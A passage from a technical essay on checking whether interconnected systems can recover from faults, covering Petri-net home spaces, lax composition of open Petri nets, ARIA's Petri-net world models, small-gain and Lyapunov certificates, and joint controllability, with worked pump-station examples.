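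*On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (Jančar and Leroux, 2022) calls a set of markings H a home space for a set X if every marking reachable from X can reach H. If H is the safe set and X contains only the starting marking, this condition is exactly possible return. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) traces the idea to work from 1983 and notes its use in analysing resilience.

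A home state is a home space with a single marking, so it is a stricter requirement than a return to safety. The stations' starting marking includes a full fuel store, which they can't refill without deliveries. Suppose we add a place *space* that counts the litres of unused capacity in the store. Each restart adds 6 tokens to it, and a delivery turns a *space* token into a *fuel* token. The starting marking is then a home state, because the system can return to it from any reachable marking. It can finish any restart in progress, fill the store, and restart the stopped pumps one at a time, refilling the store after each one, until both pumps are running and the store is full.

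Jančar and Leroux turn the home-space question into a reachability question. They define a "non-reachability core" for H as a set C of markings that can't reach H, where every marking that can't reach H can reach C. The system then has possible return exactly when it can't reach C. In the version without deliveries, one core consists of the markings in which both stations are stopped and fewer than 6 litres remain. The system can reach this core if A stops, restarts and stops again, and then B stops.

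The same argument works for a net with may and must transitions. An engineer can compute the core using only the must transitions, then check whether the system can reach it using the may transitions, which include all the must transitions. If the two sets were unrelated, no algorithm could decide the question in general, according to results Jančar and Leroux cite. A home space also doesn't specify who chooses the moves, so it doesn't establish that return can be enforced.

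In the worst case, the running time of these checks grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials. Its value at (4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Reachability is Ackermann-complete, and Jančar and Leroux proved the same for the home-space problem when X and H are definable in linear arithmetic on whole numbers. These results apply to nets in which tokens can accumulate without limit. When each place holds at most one token, reachability is PSPACE-complete. The pumping net with a 10-litre store has few enough markings to check them all.

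### Paths that appear only when nets are joined

The certified machines of Capucci and Myers pass outputs to inputs, but when the two stations share a fuel store, each affects how much fuel is available to the other. Baez (2025), in *Double Categories of Open Systems*, calls composition through a shared quantity "variable sharing". For example, two open Petri nets join by merging the places marked as outputs of one with the places marked as inputs of the other.

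One might hope to summarise each open net by its reachability relation, which lists the output markings it can produce from each input marking, with no tokens left elsewhere. Baez and Master (2018), in *Open Petri Nets*, proved that this summary composes only "laxly". If R(P) and R(Q) are the relations of two nets, then

R(Q) ∘ R(P) ⊆ R(Q joined to P),

and the joined net may have paths that the left side lacks. Their counterexample has four transitions, which we can picture as the repair of a pump motor:

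- The station turns *broken* into *sent* and *repaired* into *refitted*.
- The workshop turns *sent* into *repaired* and *refitted* into *approved*.

The input is *broken*, the output is *approved*, and the two nets share the other three places. In the joined net, a broken motor can become approved by going to the workshop, back to the station and to the workshop again. Combining the relations of the separate nets suggests that this is impossible, because the station alone can turn a broken motor only into a sent one, and the workshop alone can produce an approved motor only from a refitted one.

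A missing path can make a recoverability check wrong in either direction. Here the missing path leads back to safety, so the check raises a false alarm. If the last place were *scrapped* instead of *approved*, the missing path would lead to a point of no return, and the system could look recoverable when it isn't.

Baez and Master conjecture that the relations compose exactly for "one-way" nets, in which no transition adds tokens to an input place or removes them from an output place. A station that only burns fuel from an input place can meet this condition, but one that borrows power from a shared place and returns it can't. The conjecture would therefore not cover reusable resources modelled in this way.

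A full description of how tokens can move through each net composes exactly, but it exposes everything inside the net. *Reachability via Compositionality in Petri nets* (Sobociński and Stephens, 2013) gives a smaller exact interface for nets with at most one token per place. Each module exposes an automaton that records which interactions can occur at its boundary and in what order. *Compositional model checking of concurrent systems, with Petri nets* (Sobociński, 2016) applies this approach to a binary counter. An n-bit counter needs 2^n − 1 steps to go from all zeros to all ones, or about a million for 20 bits. The method adds one bit at a time and simplifies the automaton after each addition. The simplified automaton soon stops changing, which proves that a counter of any length can reach all ones.

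This simplification preserves only traces at the boundary, which are enough to check reachability but not whether return is possible. A simplification used to check recoverability must preserve at least fair testing.

A single number at the interface is too little for checking recoverability. *Additive Invariants of Open Petri Nets* (Bumpus, Libkind and colleagues, 2023) studies whole-number measures that add up when open nets are joined in sequence or placed side by side. It proves that a measure's values on certain nets with one transition determine its value on every open net. Such a measure can count a system's parts but can't capture how their connections affect recovery.

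### Petri nets as world models for AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is investing in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, a richer kind of Petri net, as a language for world models. ARIA's *SDCPNs* (2026), a notebook post by HASH, which leads one of the programme's technical areas, explains the formalism. The tokens carry data, called colours, which can change continuously and with random noise. Transitions can depend on this data and fire after random delays. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed the formalism at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions.

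In one of the post's several recovery problems with shared resources, a supplier sends a tanker to refill a customer's nitrogen tank after every 8 units the customer draws. The count ignores evaporation, so the tank can run dry before the count reaches 8. The customer can then draw nothing more, so no order goes out and the production line never restarts. A plain Petri net is enough to find this point of no return.

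Other examples need more than a plain net. When two customers share one tanker, a customer that needs a refill may have to wait about 19 hours: 9 for the other customer's delivery, 4 for the tanker to return and 6 for its own delivery. Its remaining 16 units last only about 17 hours. In a model of a truck depot, broken-down trucks compete for two service bays, two technicians and a stock of spare parts. A roadside breakdown takes 12 hours to repair, so if three trucks break down together, the third is back after 24 hours at the earliest, and only if there are enough parts.

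ARIA lists four structural checks for such nets: reachability, coverability (whether the net can reach at least a given number of tokens), boundedness and liveness, which includes freedom from deadlock. Home spaces are not on the list, and freedom from deadlock is no substitute, since station A could keep starting and stopping forever while station B stays stuck. The checks also require a finite state space. ARIA describes extending formal guarantees to continuous and random models as an open research problem.

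Jade Master, co-author of *Open Petri Nets*, leads a project on the theory. Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* lists £279,000 in ARIA funding for it. Master's team has developed a model-checking method based on random sampling, which HASH's Petri-net editor already uses, and now plans a temporal logic for these nets and theorems about composition to control state explosion. *Colored Petri Nets are Monoidal Double Functors* (2025) gives a categorical account of nets whose tokens carry data. However, the lax result already holds for plain nets, so a theorem that lets engineers check recovery module by module would need interfaces that expose more than reachability relations.

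### Fixed budgets or menus

The simplest way to share a resource is to give each module a fixed budget. If each module can recover within its budget regardless of what the others do, and the budgets add up to no more than the supply, the whole system can recover. The proof requires adding up the budgets once for each resource and, as with other contracts, remains valid after any change that keeps a module within its budget.

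Fixed budgets can waste a lot. If each station gets 5 of the 10 litres, both have to restart slowly and 2 litres go unused. A station that can wait only 8 minutes is lost, although the full menu could have saved it. An equal split of power is worse, because with 5 kW each, neither station can draw the 6 kW it needs, even though the generator could restart both in turn. For reusable resources, a budget should therefore also specify times, such as the whole generator for A in the first 5 minutes and for B in the next 5.

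Menus avoid this waste but need more coordination, because they show that a workable combination exists without ensuring that the stations will choose it. If both stations begin a fast restart at once and burn fuel at the same rate, the store runs dry after each has used 5 litres, and neither pump is running. A rule or coordinator has to settle the choice before the stations start burning fuel. Hendriks and colleagues combine the two approaches in their video system. A manager chooses from the menus, and each stream then gets its own reserved share of bandwidth and processing.

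Neither approach protects against a resource that is missing from the interface. Suppose every restart also needs the town's only repair crew from start to finish, but neither station's interface lists the crew. According to the menus, with 10 litres of fuel A can return after 5 minutes and B after 15. But B has to wait until the crew finishes at A, so it returns after 20 minutes, which is too late if B can wait only 16. The check misses this mistake because it compares supply and demand only for listed resources. The same applies to a control input that two modules share without declaring it.

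Omitting a resource from the interfaces can also remove the plan that would have worked. If the interfaces left out fuel, "5 minutes" would dominate "15 minutes", and pruning would delete the slow restart. An engineer who later learned of the 10-litre limit would find only fast restarts on the menus and conclude that the stations could not both recover. The engineer would have to go back to the modules to restore the slow plan.

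## Bounds on how strongly modules affect each other

Modules can disturb each other even when they share no scarce resource. If station A's pressure rises, the pressure at station B's end of the main rises too, and B's controller has to correct the deviation. A module's gain bounds how much its deviation can grow per unit of deviation at its inputs.

Gains are more flexible than the fixed limits in the contracts that Monir and colleagues compute. Their method rejected the pair with a coupling of 0.1, but gains are enough to prove that both modules' deviations die out. Each module in the pair has a gain of 0.2, so its deviation eventually falls to at most a fifth of its neighbour's largest deviation.

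### Input-to-state stability

A module is input-to-state stable if its initial deviation fades and whatever remains is limited by the size of its inputs. Let x(t) be the deviation of the module's state from its target and u the deviation of its inputs. The definition, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989 and which Mironchenko (2024) sets out in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, requires that

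|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u|)

for every starting state, every bounded input and every time t ≥ 0. The function β increases with the initial deviation and falls to zero over time. The function γ is the gain, which is zero for a zero input and increases with the input.

With no input, such a module returns to its target from any starting state, and β limits how long this takes. An interface that exposes both functions therefore provides a bound on return time as well as a limit on outside influence.

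Knowing that each module is stable by itself is not enough. Mironchenko gives the example

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂·x₁² and x₂′ = −x₂,

where the prime denotes a rate of change. Each deviation dies out if the other is zero. For positive starting values, solving the equations shows that both die out together only if the product x₁·x₂ starts below 2. If it starts above 2, x₁ becomes infinite in finite time. From x₁ = x₂ = 2 this takes about 0.35 time units, even though x₂ shrinks throughout.

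### The small-gain condition

A linear pair shows how gains combine. Let x₁ and x₂ be the pressure deviations at stations A and B, with time in minutes, and suppose that

x₁′ = −x₁ + a·x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂ + b·x₁.

If B's deviation never exceeds m, A's deviation satisfies |x₁(t)| ≤ e^(−t)·|x₁(0)| + |a|·m, so A's gain is |a|. By the same argument, B's gain is |b|. A deviation of m at B can therefore sustain a deviation of at most |a|·m at A, which can sustain at most |a|·|b|·m at B. If |a|·|b| is less than 1, the bound shrinks each time around the loop, and both deviations decay to zero.

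| a | b | Product of gains | Small-gain test | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Pass | Deviations die out |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | Fail | Deviations grow, doubling about every 3.5 minutes |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 | Fail | Deviations die out |

In the second row, each station is stable alone and the pair is not. The third row is a false alarm.

For nonlinear modules, the gains are functions rather than numbers. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved that the same idea works if composing the two gains gives a function smaller than the identity. In Mironchenko's version, the condition is

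(id + ρ) ∘ γ₁₂ ∘ (id + ρ) ∘ γ₂₁(r) < r for every r > 0,

where γ₁₂ is the effect of module 2 on module 1, γ₂₁ is the reverse, id is the identity function and ρ is a safety margin that grows without limit. The interconnected system is then input-to-state stable too, so it can serve as a module in a larger system.

Stations that pass the test may still return to their targets slowly. If both start 8 units away, each alone would take 2.1 minutes to get within 1 unit. With a = b = 0.5, they take 4.2 minutes, and with a = b = 0.95, they take 42 minutes. An engineer needs β as well as the gains to check whether the stations will meet a deadline.

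Testing every pair separately is not enough when there are more than two modules. Suppose 20 stations have the same dynamics and each has a gain of 0.06 from each of the others. The product of the two gains in any pair is only 0.0036, but if all the stations deviate together, each receives 19 × 0.06 = 1.14 times the common deviation, and the deviations grow. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2009) treats n modules at once by collecting all the gains into one operator, which takes a list of deviations and returns the bounds they impose on one another. The paper's condition is roughly that the operator reduces at least one entry of every list that is not all zeros.

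Adding a station can therefore break the proof even if no existing station changes. This doesn't happen if each station affects only two neighbours, since the gains then add up to 0.12 however long the chain is. Mironchenko presents a theorem for infinite networks in which each module has finitely many neighbours and the bounds hold uniformly. An infinite network over-approximates large finite ones, so engineers can use it when they don't know how many modules the final system will have.

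### What a gain loses by ignoring signs

The stations in the last two rows of the table have the same gains, so an interface that lists only gains cannot distinguish a system that recovers from one that doesn't. The difference lies in the sign of b. When b is negative, excess pressure at A lowers the pressure at B, which in turn lowers the pressure at A, so the coupling opposes the original deviation. The proof takes one line, because the two coupling terms cancel:

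(x₁² + x₂²)′ = −2(x₁² + x₂²).

The deviations die out as fast as they would without any coupling. An interface that drops the sign makes this proof impossible.

Arcak and Sontag (2007), in *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems*, show how much the sign can be worth. They study networks of biochemical reactions, in which the last product of a chain often inhibits the first step. For a loop of n such modules with one inhibiting link, the product of the gains only has to satisfy

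γ₁ · γ₂ · … · γₙ < 1 / cos(π/n)ⁿ.

The small-gain test would require the product to be below 1. Here there is no limit for two modules, as the pair of stations illustrates, and the limit is 8 for three modules, 4 for four and about 1.65 for ten. The advantage over the small-gain test shrinks as the loop gets longer.

Arcak and Sontag extend the test to networks of any shape. Each link needs a gain and a sign, which together fill in a matrix. The network is stable if positive weights, one per link, can be chosen so that the weighted sum of the modules' stored "energy" decreases. The sign adds only one bit per link to the interface. However, it must be the same over the signal's whole range, so the method doesn't apply to a coupling that helps at low pressure and harms at high pressure.

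### Lyapunov functions and slack

Engineers usually prove input-to-state stability without solving the equations, by finding a Lyapunov function φ of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing except where inputs push it up. This function is a certificate because anyone can check the decrease by substituting the module's equations.

Capucci and Myers, whose yes-or-no certificates show only that a system stays safe, use Lyapunov functions in the quantitative half of their framework. The assumption α and the guarantee γ become real-valued functions. The value α(i) limits how strongly an input i can push φ up, and γ(o) measures how far an output o is from its target value. A module with view function v has a certificate if, for all states x and inputs i,

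φ′ + φ(x) ≤ α(i) + λ(φ(x)),

γ(v(x)) ≤ φ(x).

φ′ is the rate of change of φ under the input i. The function λ is the slack, the part of the module's natural decay that the certificate does not guarantee. If λ is zero and there is no input, φ falls at least as fast as e^(−t). The module is input-to-state stable if r − λ(r) increases from zero without limit, so that some decay remains for deviations of every size.

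The wiring has its own slack κ. Let the modules' outputs be o₁, …, oₙ, and let i₁, …, iₙ be the inputs that the wiring computes from these outputs and the outside input i. If α and γ are the contract for the whole system and o is its output, the wiring must satisfy

α(i) + κ(γ₁(o₁) + … + γₙ(oₙ)) ≥ α₁(i₁) + … + αₙ(iₙ),

γ₁(o₁) + … + γₙ(oₙ) ≥ γ(o).

The first inequality requires the outside input and the modules' own outputs to account for everything the modules receive. The slack κ measures how much the outputs contribute.

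For two modules in series, the outside input i goes to module 1, and module 1's output m goes to module 2. The whole system inherits module 1's assumption, so α = α₁, and the first inequality becomes

α₁(i) + κ(γ₁(m) + γ₂(o₂)) ≥ α₁(i) + α₂(m).

The terms α₁(i) cancel. The inequality must also hold when module 2's output is at its target and γ₂(o₂) is zero, so the condition is

κ(γ₁(m)) ≥ α₂(m) for every m.

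In words, module 1's guarantee about the connecting signal, adjusted by the slack, must cover module 2's assumption about it. (The worked example in Capucci and Myers has α₁ in place of α₂ here, apparently because of swapped indices.)

Slacks add up when systems are combined. The total of all the modules' slacks and the wiring's slack must still leave some decay, so the slack acts as a budget that each connection uses up. The two stations show how this works. With φ = x₁² for station A, the inequality 2a·x₁·x₂ ≤ x₁² + a²·x₂² gives

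(x₁²)′ + x₁² ≤ a²·x₂².

Station A therefore has a certificate with no slack and the assumption a²·x₂². Station B has a matching certificate with b². If |a| = |b|, joining the stations in a loop requires a wiring slack of κ(r) = a²·r. For a = b = 0.5, the slack uses a quarter of the decay, and the certificate proves that x₁² + x₂² falls at a rate of at least 0.75 per minute. The true rate can be as low as 1, so the bound is fairly tight. For a = b = 1.2, the slack is 1.44·r, which exceeds the budget.

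The pair with a = 1.2 and b = −1.2 also needs a slack of 1.44·r, because squaring the inputs removes their signs. Dissipativity methods, including the test in Arcak and Sontag, avoid this loss by allowing products of a module's input and output, such as x₁·x₂, in the bound on φ′. The stability condition in Capucci and Myers requires the assumption to depend only on the input, so the assumption cannot contain such products.

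The scale of each certificate also matters. Suppose A feeds B with a coupling of 1.2 and B does not affect A. This system is always stable, but the certificates above would again need a slack of 1.44·r. Doubling A's certificate to 2·x₁² doubles its guarantee and halves the required slack to 0.72·r, which is within the budget. However, it also doubles A's assumption, so the combined certificate allows outside inputs to have a larger effect. Modules certified by different teams may need such rescaling before their certificates can be combined, so the interface should allow it.

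### Finding the bounds

*A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Kim, Arcak and Seshia, 2017) combines gains with contracts. A parametric contract is a family of ordinary contracts. If the inputs meet the assumption with parameter p, the outputs meet the guarantee with parameter λ(p). A gain is a special case, in which p is the largest input deviation and λ(p) the largest output deviation. The parameters can also describe other behaviour, including recurrence (a condition holds again and again) and some liveness properties. As an example, Kim and colleagues certify that two connected freeway segments have intermittent congestion.

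In *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts*, Al Khatib and Zamani (2020) extend the theorem to any number of modules and also design the controllers. The check feeds each module's guarantee into its neighbours' assumptions, computes new guarantees, and repeats. If the parameters converge to the same values from every starting point, the whole system satisfies the guarantee with those values.

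For example, suppose each station's largest deviation is at most half its neighbour's, plus 1 unit from outside. If the bound starts at 10, repeating the calculation gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the bound approaches 2. With a factor of 1.2 instead of one half, the bound rises to 13, then 16.6, and keeps growing.

This reasoning is circular but sound, because it starts from the assumption that no deviation exceeds 10, which already holds. The two stations that each waited for the other to restart had no such starting point. Someone must therefore supply a recovery proof with an initial bound that covers the fault.

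Al Khatib and Zamani divide the range of possible neighbour behaviour into parts and design a separate controller for each, so a module can guarantee more when its neighbours disturb it less. If no division up to a chosen fineness works, the algorithm returns "unknown". Their example is a road network with any number of segments from three up, each with ten links. The outflow from a link depends on the free space in the next one, so congestion spreads backwards.

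When two contracts don't fit together, engineers need a way to adjust them. Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023), in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, propose one in which each module exchanges limits only with its neighbours:

1. Compute the widest range of neighbours' outputs under which the module can stay in its safe region.
2. Compute the smallest region in which the module can then promise to stay.
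3. Check that every neighbour's promised outputs lie within the range from step 1.
4. If they don't, shrink the safe region of the neighbour responsible and repeat.

The calculations use sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This takes too much computation for large systems, but here each calculation involves only one module.

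Tan and colleagues give two examples, a platoon of cars and the regulation of room temperatures. In the platoon, each car's speed affects only the car behind. The procedure starts with the last car, works out how much variation it can tolerate in the speed of the car ahead, and passes that limit forward. Because the influence runs one way, the procedure always finishes, and it finds compatible contracts of the chosen polynomial form whenever they exist. They prove a similar result for networks of identical modules, where the search is for one contract shared by all modules. For other networks with loops, any contracts the procedure finds are correct, but it may miss some that exist. A failure therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe, and they suggest merging a few modules into one and trying again.

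These contracts promise that modules stay in a region, but they contain something useful for recovery. Each region consists of the states where a barrier function h is at least zero, and the sum-of-squares condition requires

h′ + c·h ≥ ε

for positive constants c and ε, at every state and not just inside the region. If a fault pushes the module out to h = −H, then h must rise, and it reaches zero within

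(1/c) · ln(1 + c·H/ε).

This return-time bound follows directly from the certificate. It holds only while the neighbours' outputs stay within the assumed range, so it covers one module failing among healthy ones but not several failing together.

Most other methods for large networks also use small-gain or dissipativity reasoning, according to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026). *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) uses dissipativity. Each module supplies a local barrier function and a small matrix that describes its exchange with its neighbours. If the combined matrices satisfy one condition, the sum of the local functions certifies that the whole system is safe. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) develops a small-gain theorem for safety that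 is meant to be easier to check than earlier ones.

According to the survey, compositional methods usually need exact knowledge of the dynamics, which is often unavailable. To avoid this requirement, *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) computes each subsystem's certificate from data and combines the results by small-gain reasoning. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) also doesn't require knowing how the modules are connected, and it covers infinitely many of them. Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to this kind of proof, at least when the couplings are weak. But these certificates show that a network never enters an unsafe region, and don't establish whether it could leave one.

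### Where a bound holds

Many gains are valid only in part of the state space. In Mironchenko's nonlinear pair, the first module has a gain of at most 1 if its own deviation starts at 1 or less and its neighbour's deviation never exceeds 1. Outside these limits it has no gain, because even a constant input can drive its deviation to infinity. An interface that stated "gain 1" without the limits would make the pair look safe to combine for deviations of any size.

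The same can happen in a loop that passes a stability test at its target. Arcak and Sontag describe three modules with inhibiting feedback, in which the product of the gains near equilibrium is 7.5, just under the limit of 8. Small deviations die out, but their simulation starting with all three variables 20% above equilibrium went into a lasting oscillation. The feedback becomes much steeper away from equilibrium, and the local gain is about 15 or more once the third variable falls more than 4% below its equilibrium value.

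A smaller region can also help, because the worst case within it is milder. Arcak and Sontag point out that if the variables can never leave certain intervals, engineers may compute the gains on those intervals alone and get lower values. An interface could therefore list several gains, each with its own region. *Interconnecting a System Having a Single Input-to-State Gain* (2015) studies the case where one module has a single gain and the other's gain depends on the region.

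The region has to contain the whole path, including any overshoot that β allows, and not just the starting point, because deviations can grow before they shrink. Suppose x₁′ = −x₁ + 4·x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 at the start. Both deviations eventually die out, but x₁ first rises to 2.9. If module 1's bound holds only up to 2.5, the proof fails even though both deviations start at 2 or less.

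Recovery makes this requirement harder to meet. A stability proof concerns a system that returns unaided under fixed controllers, while recovery may need large deliberate moves. Suppose engineers measured a gain of 0.5 from station A to station B in normal operation, when A's pressure varied by at most 1 bar. Restarting A's pump sends a surge of 3 bar through the main. Extrapolating the gain predicts a deviation of 1.5 bar at B, but the surge would trip a protective switch that shuts B down whenever the incoming pressure is more than 2 bar off target. To rule this out, A's interface must give the largest deviation A sends out during recovery, and B's interface must show that its bound holds for deviations up to that size.

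Some recoveries also have to increase a module's deviation from its target before reducing it. If station A can clear a blocked intake only by stopping its pump for ten minutes, its deviation rises during the stop, and no Lyapunov function that measures distance from the target can certify that step. A small-gain proof can still cover the last stage, once both stations are back in the region where their gains are valid. The earlier stage needs a different argument, such as a restart order with return-time bounds.

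A gain also depends on the module's controller, so it may change when a backup takes over. Takayama and colleagues faced this problem in their two-layer design. A safety filter that overrides the control input changes how the fast controller follows its commands, which invalidates the planner's model of it. They therefore adjust the command instead, which leaves the fast controller unchanged and its certificates valid. If a backup replaces the controller outright, the interface must include separate gains for the backup.

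Replacing a module's controller can also lower its gain. Jiang and colleagues showed how feedback can give a module a chosen gain. In the pair with a = b = 1.2, suppose a backup controller at station A adds a correction of −2·x₁. A's equation becomes x₁′ = −3·x₁ + 1.2·x₂, its gain falls from 1.2 to 0.4, and the product of the gains falls from 1.44 to 0.48, so both deviations shrink to zero. But if A's actuator can supply a correction of at most 5 units, the new gain is valid only while A's deviation is 2.5 or less.

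## Whether the parts can be steered back together

Modules that need steering to recover may have to share a control input, such as one valve upstream of two stations. Each module may then be recoverable on its own with that input, even though the two can't be recovered together. Joint controllability is the ability to steer all modules to their targets at once with the control inputs the system actually has.

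### Two modules on one input

A system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Lund University's *Linear Systems* (2019) defines controllability as the ability to bring every state to zero, which is closer to recovery. The two definitions agree for linear differential equations with constant coefficients.

Suppose two modules have deviations x₁ and x₂ that obey, with time in minutes,

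x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = x₂ + u.

Either deviation grows if left alone. With an input of its own, either module is controllable. For example, u = −2·x₁ gives x₁′ = −x₁. But if both modules have to use the same u, subtracting the equations gives

(x₁ − x₂)′ = x₁ − x₂.

The input u cancels out of the difference between the two deviations, so the difference grows as e^t whatever the value of u. A difference of 0.01 reaches 1 after 4.6 minutes. Both deviations can return to zero only if they are exactly equal at the start.

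If module 2 instead grows twice as fast, so that x₂′ = 2·x₂ + u, the pair is controllable. For example, u = 4·x₁ − 9·x₂ brings both deviations to zero. Nobody looking at module 1 alone would choose this strategy, because from x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0 it begins with a positive input, which pushes x₁ up to 0.26 before both deviations decay to zero.

*Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) gives a general test. A linear system x′ = Ax + Bu with n state variables is controllable if and only if the columns of B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B span the whole n-dimensional space. In both pairs above, B is (1, 1). For the identical modules, AB is also (1, 1), so the columns span only a line. For the other pair, AB is (1, 2), so they span the plane.

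### Limited inputs

Controllability allows inputs of any size, but real actuators have limits. Suppose |u| ≤ 1 in the controllable pair. Module 1 can recover alone whenever |x₁| is below 1, since at x₁ = 1 the strongest correction only holds it still. Similarly, module 2 can recover alone whenever |x₂| is below 1/2. The state (0.9, −0.4) meets both conditions, but no input can bring both modules back.

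To see why, suppose some input did bring both deviations to zero at time T. Solving the equations backwards from T gives

x₁(0) = −∫ e^(−t)·u(t) dt and x₂(0) = −∫ e^(−2t)·u(t) dt,

where both integrals run from 0 to T. Their difference is

x₁(0) − x₂(0) = −∫ (e^(−t) − e^(−2t))·u(t) dt.

The bracket is never negative, and its integral over all future time is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Since |u| is at most 1, the parts can be steered back together only if their starting deviations differ by less than 1/2. At (0.9, −0.4) the deviations differ by 1.3, so the parts cannot be steered back together from there.

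The same method gives the exact set of recoverable states:

(1 + x₁)²/4 − 1/2 < x₂ < 1/2 − (1 − x₁)²/4.

If x₁ is 0.9, x₂ must lie between about 0.40 and 0.50. The set covers exactly one third of the rectangle in which each module can recover alone.

A yes-or-no test for controllability does not show how much the modules' starting deviations can differ if both are to be corrected. If module 2's growth rate were 1.1 instead of 2, the pair would still be controllable, but the starting deviations would have to differ by less than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. An interface for modules with a shared input therefore has to state their growth rates and the limits on the input, not just that each module is controllable.

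A module can also cede part of its input. Sánchez-Amores, Maestre and Trodden (2023), in *A bound on the existence of the maximum jointly invariant set*, divide an agent's input into a private part and a public part that another agent may use, and bound how much the first agent can cede. Module 1 shows why a bound exists. If it cedes a share c of its input and the neighbour uses that share in the worst possible way, module 1 has 1 − c left and needs c of that to cancel the neighbour's effect. It can therefore recover only from deviations below 1 − 2c, so a module that must recover from 0.6 has to cede less than 0.2.

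### Modules in parallel, in series and in a loop

Gilbert worked out how connecting linear modules affects controllability. In a parallel connection, two modules receive the same input. If all their characteristic roots (their natural rates of growth or decay) are different, the combination is controllable exactly when each module is.

If the modules have a root in common, the combined system can lose controllability. In Gilbert's example, two identical modules follow x′ = −x + u. No input can change the difference between them, but the difference decays on its own. Losing controllability therefore prevents recovery only if the part that the input cannot affect does not decay, as with two identical modules that follow x′ = x + u.

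In a series connection, the danger comes from transfer functions that cancel. A transfer function describes how a linear module that starts at rest turns inputs into outputs, as a ratio of polynomials in a variable s. The roots of the denominator are the poles, which are the module's rates of growth or decay. The roots of the numerator are the zeros, which are rates that the module blocks. Suppose module A obeys x₁′ = −x₁ + u and sends out v = u − 2·x₁, while module B obeys x₂′ = x₂ + v. Their transfer functions are

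(s − 1)/(s + 1) for A and 1/(s − 1) for B.

Each module is controllable on its own, but connecting them in series gives (x₂ − x₁)′ = x₂ − x₁, so any nonzero difference between their states grows exponentially, as before. Multiplying the transfer functions cancels the factor s − 1 and leaves 1/(s + 1), which looks like a single stable module. Gilbert calls such cases hidden instabilities.

Gilbert proved that a series connection is controllable only if both modules are, but two controllable modules can still form an uncontrollable connection. In that case, the part that the input can no longer reach lies in the downstream module. Feeding the downstream module's output back to the upstream module doesn't restore controllability, because the loop is controllable exactly when the series connection is.

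Gilbert considers exact cancellation unlikely when the modules are unrelated, but engineers often choose one module to compensate for another. They can then create the problem deliberately, for example by picking A to remove the unwanted factor s − 1 from B's response.

Connecting modules can cut part of the system off from its inputs or outputs. To test for this, each module must expose its poles and zeros before any are canceled. Modules with several inputs and outputs must also expose which combinations of signals each pole and zero affects. Gilbert's simpler check compares the total number of state variables in the modules with the smallest number that could produce the combined transfer function. If the total is larger, the connection has cut off part of the system.

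The count works only if the modules report all their state variables, and transfer functions don't show all of them. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that input-output relations determine only the part of a linear system that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal. One of Gilbert's examples is a transfer function with two inputs and two outputs. It needs at least three state variables, though it seems to need only two, and Gilbert draws a system with five that has the same transfer function.

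### Controllability in terms of trajectories

Fong, Sobociński and Rapisarda (2015), in *A categorical approach to open and interconnected dynamical systems*, treat controllability without dividing signals into inputs and outputs. They describe a linear system in discrete time by the set of signals it permits at its boundary, where each signal extends infinitely into the past and future. Following the control theorist Jan Willems, they call a system controllable if it can switch from any permitted signal to any other within finite time.

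One way to write such a system is as a constraint, A·x = B·y. Here x and y are the signals on its two sides, and A and B are matrices of polynomials in s, which now stands for a delay of one step. The main example in Fong and colleagues is

(s + 1)·x = (s + 1)·y.

If the circuit's memory starts at zero, y always equals x and the circuit behaves like a plain wire. In general, x − y alternates between some value c and −c forever. No signal can change c, so the system is not controllable.

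The two modules that share an input have the same form. Eliminating the shared input u gives (D − 1)·x₁ = (D − 1)·x₂ for the identical pair and (D − 1)·x₁ = (D − 2)·x₂ for the controllable pair, where D denotes the rate of change. When there is one signal on each side, the system is controllable exactly when the two polynomials in D have no common factor.

Fong and colleagues prove that a system is controllable if and only if it can also be written as

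x = R·z and y = S·z,

where z is a signal that nothing restricts. In category theory, the constraint form is a cospan and the form with a free signal is a span. The span form leads to a rule for composition. Suppose one controllable system has x = R₁·z and y = S₁·z, and another has y = R₂·z′ and w = S₂·z′. Joining them at y produces a controllable system if the middle piece, S₁·z = R₂·z′, is controllable.

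This rule uses S₁ and R₂ but not R₁ or S₂, so each module only has to reveal how its free signal drives the shared boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a failed test doesn't prove that the whole is uncontrollable. The same algebra gives the largest controllable part of a system, which for the example above is the plain wire. However, the theory places no limits on inputs, so it cannot be used to show that (0.9, −0.4) is unrecoverable.

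### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles nonlinear systems with limited inputs. It works backwards from a target set, using a function ℓ that is zero or negative exactly on the target. For a system z′ = f(z, u), a computer solves

∂V/∂t + min over u of (∇V · f(z, u)) = 0, with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z),

for negative times t. At each state, the minimum picks the input that lowers V fastest. V(z, t) is then zero or negative exactly when some input takes the state z to the target after |t| units of time. If disturbances act on the system, the equation also includes their worst case.

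The computer stores V on a grid, so the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 251 points per dimension has about 16 million points in three dimensions and 2.5 × 10^14 in six.

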